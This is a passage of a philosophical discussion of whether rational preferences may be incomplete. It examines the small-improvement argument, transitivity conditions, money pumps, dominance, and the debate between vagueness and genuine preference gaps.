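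## The small-improvement argument that preferences may be incomplete

Gustafsson and Hammond argue against gaps by looking at series of choices, whereas the main argument for gaps needs only three options. Ronald de Sousa presented it in 1974 with the example of a woman who seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and accepting $1,000. If she were indifferent, she would prefer $1,500 to her virtue, because she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. But she doesn't, and de Sousa concluded that the money and the virtue are incomparable.

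Raz applied the same reasoning to value, using the example of the careers in law and music. Chang also uses it, but she doesn't conclude that the careers are incomparable. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she denies that bearers of value are ever incomparable and argues that they can be compared in more ways than people usually suppose, adding parity as a further way.

For the woman choosing between law and music, the argument has four premises:

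1. She prefers neither the worse-paid legal career, A−, nor the musical career, B, to the other.
2. She prefers the better-paid legal career, A, to A−, but she doesn't prefer A to B.
3. If she were indifferent between A− and B, she would prefer A to B, because she prefers A to A−.
4. There is nothing irrational about her preferences.

The first three premises imply that she has a gap between A− and B, by the reasoning of the small-improvement test. If her preferences are also rational, rational preferences may be incomplete.

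The third premise relies on PI-transitivity (P for strict preference, I for indifference): if X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z. This follows from transitivity but not from quasi-transitivity. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter claimed in 2016 that the argument doesn't need it. They suppose that A− and B are equally good, replace B with A− in the claim that A isn't better than B, and get the contradiction that A isn't better than A−. But as *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023) points out, equally good careers are still different careers. The point at issue is whether we may substitute one for the other in a comparison with A.

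### Running the argument backwards

Someone who is sure of completeness can accept the other premises and reject the third premise. By completeness, an agent who prefers neither A− nor B to the other is indifferent between them. If she also prefers A to A− but not to B, her preferences violate PI-transitivity. If these preferences are not irrational, then rational preferences may be intransitive. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* makes this argument and concludes that small improvements give us no reason to reject completeness unless we already trust transitivity more than completeness.

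One can also keep both principles and deny that a fully rational person would have these preferences. Donald Regan holds that she should conclude only that she is uncertain how the careers compare.

Transitivity has many alleged counterexamples, and Messerli and Reuter's experiments suggest that most people would violate it in hard cases like this one. Completeness is also disputed. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, hard to accept even as an ideal. The 2023 paper reports its author's weak intuition that transitivity is the more central of the two, but says that the small-improvement argument does nothing to support it.

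That is correct, but anyone who is surer that a valid argument's conclusion is false than that its premises are true can reverse the argument and reject a premise. How much this matters here depends on how the positions left open by the reversal compare.

### Where the gap has to be

In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) examine exactly when such arguments reveal a gap, and also consider changes that make an option slightly worse or leave it just as good. The argument needs the principle that X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z when the change is a worsening, and transitive indifference when it is neutral.

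Their example of a neutral change is a music lover who finds two Bob Dylan concerts equally good. She has no preference between the first concert and a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she prefers the second concert to the opera. If her indifference is transitive, she can't be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, because she would then be indifferent between the second concert and the opera.

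These principles imply that the gap is between the two original options. Van Hees and colleagues prove that Suzumura consistency is enough if we want to show only that there is a gap somewhere among the three. We can check this for the careers by listing every set of preferences that fits the first two premises. In each row, she prefers A to A−.

| Between A− and B | Between A and B | Quasi-transitive | PI-transitive | Suzumura-consistent |
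| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| indifferent | indifferent | yes | no | no |
| indifferent | prefers B | no | no | no |
| indifferent | gap | yes | no | yes |
| gap | indifferent | yes | yes | yes |
| gap | prefers B | no | yes | yes |
| gap | gap | yes | yes | yes |

Acyclicity leaves all six rows, so it can't establish that there is a gap. Suzumura consistency leaves the last four, which all have a gap somewhere. PI-transitivity leaves the last three, which all have a gap between A− and B. Full transitivity leaves only the last row, the souring case.

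Quasi-transitivity can't reveal one either, since it allows the first row, where her preferences are complete. But an agent needs only quasi-transitivity to have a way of avoiding regret when unforeseen options appear. So someone who accepts transitivity only because it prevents that regret isn't justified in accepting the third premise. She would need a separate reason to think that strict preference carries over indifference.

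Van Hees and colleagues conclude from these results that the woman may still have an optimal option, because some complete and acyclic ranking always fits the premises. If she has a gap, her preferences are Suzumura-consistent, which they think may be enough for rational choice. So they suggest that her situation may be a problem only if her preferences are complete. This is too optimistic about gaps, because Suzumura consistency still allows her to swap A for B and then B for A−, so she also needs a choice rule that forbids this.

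### The price of keeping completeness

A defender of completeness who accepts the first two premises is left with the first two rows. Neither is Suzumura-consistent, so she can't give up PI-transitivity and keep the weaker condition of Suzumura consistency. Each row also implies a cycle of strict preferences between lotteries, given the dominance principle Gustafsson used in 2010.

A single coin toss is enough to make her position look strange. Suppose the woman can have one of two tickets:

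| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | B |
| Second | A− | A |

If her preferences are complete, she finds B at least as good as A, because she doesn't prefer A to B. She also prefers A to A−, so by dominance she should prefer the first ticket. But the second ticket guarantees her a career in law, while the first may make her a musician. If she can't decide between law and music, a slightly higher salary on heads hardly seems enough to make her prefer the first ticket. If she prefers neither ticket, she doesn't find B at least as good as A, so she has a gap between A and B.

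This version of the argument uses dominance instead of PI-transitivity. Someone sure of completeness could still keep it by rejecting dominance, but that is harder than giving up transitive indifference. If an agent finds the first ticket's prize at least as good however the coin lands, and better if it lands heads, it is hard to see what the second ticket has in its favour.

*The argument from small improvement is a red herring* notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, and infers that they don't seem to favour transitivity over completeness. But a person who reverses the small-improvement argument accepts completeness, so these pumps apply to her. She could reply, as Arif Ahmed has argued, that someone with cyclic preferences who foresees the trades can refuse them. She could also point to Gustafsson's forcing pump against gaps, but that pump relies on separability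 and precaution, and it seems easier to reject one of those than dominance.

### If transitivity goes because of gaps

Bradley drops transitivity because he thinks it forces comparisons on agents whose preferences may reasonably have gaps. But the small-improvement argument uses transitivity to show that preferences may have such gaps. Someone who accepts gaps because of that argument and then follows Bradley in dropping transitivity gives up a premise she relied on.

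Bradley's teacher is an example of the third row, with Ann as A, Bob as A− and Carol as B, so her ranking violates the part of transitivity that the argument relies on. A defender of the argument would say that her ranking is incomplete between Bob and Carol, while Bradley says it is incomplete between Ann and Carol.

Bradley's position is still consistent. He doesn't rest his case for gaps on small improvements, since he regards it as fairly uncontroversial that rationality doesn't require completeness. He also keeps Suzumura consistency, so he can accept the weaker conclusion that there is a gap somewhere, which is enough to deny completeness.

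But the location of the gap affects what an agent may choose. Suppose the woman can choose among all three careers. If she has gaps between B and both legal careers, Bradley's Strong Maximality rule permits A and B. If she is instead indifferent between A− and B, as in the third row, the rule permits only A, just as it left only Ann in the teacher's case. So if we give up PI-transitivity and use Strong Maximality, we can know that her preferences are incomplete without knowing whether she may become a musician.

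### Incomplete or indeterminate?

Her preferences could instead be complete but indeterminate. It is then definitely true that she prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent, but there is no definite fact about which. If she has a gap between A and B, it is definitely true that none of the three holds. Broome takes the indeterminacy view of value, saying that there is only soft incommensurateness.

The two readings are easy to confuse. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, point out that people will say of a man with thinning hair that he isn't bald, but isn't not bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so they probably mean that he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. Similarly, people who say that neither of two comedians is funnier, and that they aren't equally funny, may only mean that neither is definitely funnier and that they aren't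 definitely equally funny. If the first two premises are true only in this weaker sense, it doesn't follow that there is a gap.

Dorr and colleagues also suggest that the standard of comparison may shift during the argument. A hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that one more teaching job would have put one of them ahead, because by the committee's coarse standard it wouldn't have. We may be using a coarse standard when we compare law with music, and a finer one when we compare two salaries in law.

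Chang replies that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases. We can settle by stipulation whether a man with thinning hair counts as bald, but if we stipulate which of two careers is better, it remains open whether we chose correctly. Dorr and colleagues answer with a series of careers that alternates between law and music and improves very gradually. At every step, we're inclined to deny that the career is good while the one before it isn't. But if all these denials were true, the last career couldn't be good unless the first one was. Vague terms typically behave this way, and it is hard to see how these judgements feel any different from the comparisons Chang has in mind.

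Broome argues that vagueness rules out gaps in value. Suppose B is neither better nor worse than a legal career over some range of legal salaries. Near the top of this range, it should be vague whether the legal career is better, though B definitely isn't better than it. Broome thinks that if one option isn't better than a second, and it isn't false that the second is better, then the second is better. The legal career would then be better, so the range would have a sharp boundary. Since comparisons of value are vague, he concludes that there is no such range.

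Dorr and colleagues agree that there are no gaps, but they reject Broome's principle because of a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is vague whether the crown is already part of the statue. The original bronze isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. It similarly implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some but not all of the crown, which is certainly wrong.

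The choice between the two readings also affects the case for transitivity. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may only be indeterminate. In the chain case, if the agent has a preference gap between X and Z, the dominance argument behind his earlier pump doesn't apply. If the agent's ranking of them is merely indeterminate, every way of settling it makes the agent prefer X, prefer Z or be indifferent. Preferring Z or being indifferent leaves the agent open to a pump, so it must settle on preferring X.

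So if defenders of the small-improvement argument are right that rational preferences may have gaps, they can't use a money pump to establish the transitivity they rely on. They can use one against the first two rows of the table, where preferences are complete, but not against the third. The money pump therefore supports a gap somewhere, as Suzumura consistency did, but doesn't show that the gap lies between A− and B.

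### The case from ordinary comparisons

Dorr and colleagues give two main arguments that any two things we can assess in some respect are comparable in that respect. One starts from inferences that sound valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better." But if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false.

An opponent could say that anyone who compares the papers assumes they are comparable. We would then expect "Taylor's paper might be as good as Kyle's" to sound presumptuous when each is better in some respects. It doesn't, so this explanation seems weak.

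Their other argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose that A is a good career, that A− just fails to be one, and that B is incomparable with both. If B is good, it is better than A−. If B isn't good, A is better than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition.

A believer in gaps could say that no gap crosses the line between good careers and the rest, although salaries near that line are not special. The same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so every gap would have to fit between these lines, even though law and music are no easier to compare near the lines than elsewhere.

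*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) defends incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One possible defence is to reject the principle. Suppose there are two acceptable ways of weighing money against music, and a career is good if it scores at least 5 on both. Career A scores 5 on each, while career B scores 3 on one and 9 on the other. Then A is good and B isn't, but A isn't better than B, because B scores higher on one weighing.

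The drawback is that we have to deny the obvious-sounding principle that a good career is better than one that isn't good. The two weighings do explain why the principle is usually safe, because it fails only if the career that isn't good still beats the good one on some acceptable weighing. Dorr and colleagues would ask why we then treat the inference as valid without checking for such exceptions, which seems a fair question.

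*Consequences of comparability* (2021) extends their arguments from value to preference. To prefer tea to coffee, they say, is to like tea more than coffee, and liking comes in degrees. If degrees of liking are always comparable, then anyone, rational or not, who has some preferences about tea and some about coffee either prefers one or is indifferent. They think we imagine otherwise because we confuse having no preference with not knowing which preference we have. To support the link between preferring and liking, they observe that the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Finnish is "I like tea more than coffee", and that Irish, Mandarin and Hindi also use explicit comparisons.

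This argument proves more than defenders of completeness usually want. Liking more is also transitive, so if preferring is liking more, nobody could have intransitive preferences, and requiring people to avoid them would be pointless. Dorr and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that anyone who can't believe it should deny that preferring is liking more, rather than change the logic of comparisons.

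That advice is worth taking for many of the agents in this debate. John and David's pizza committee has a gap between anchovy and mushroom because its members disagree, and nothing about their disagreement is vague or unknown. Dorr and colleagues allow that people can stipulate relations that don't follow the logic of ordinary comparisons, and the committee's preference relation is one of these. Their arguments may show that the committee's preferences aren't degrees of liking, but they don't remove the gap or establish what the committee should do when it reaches one.
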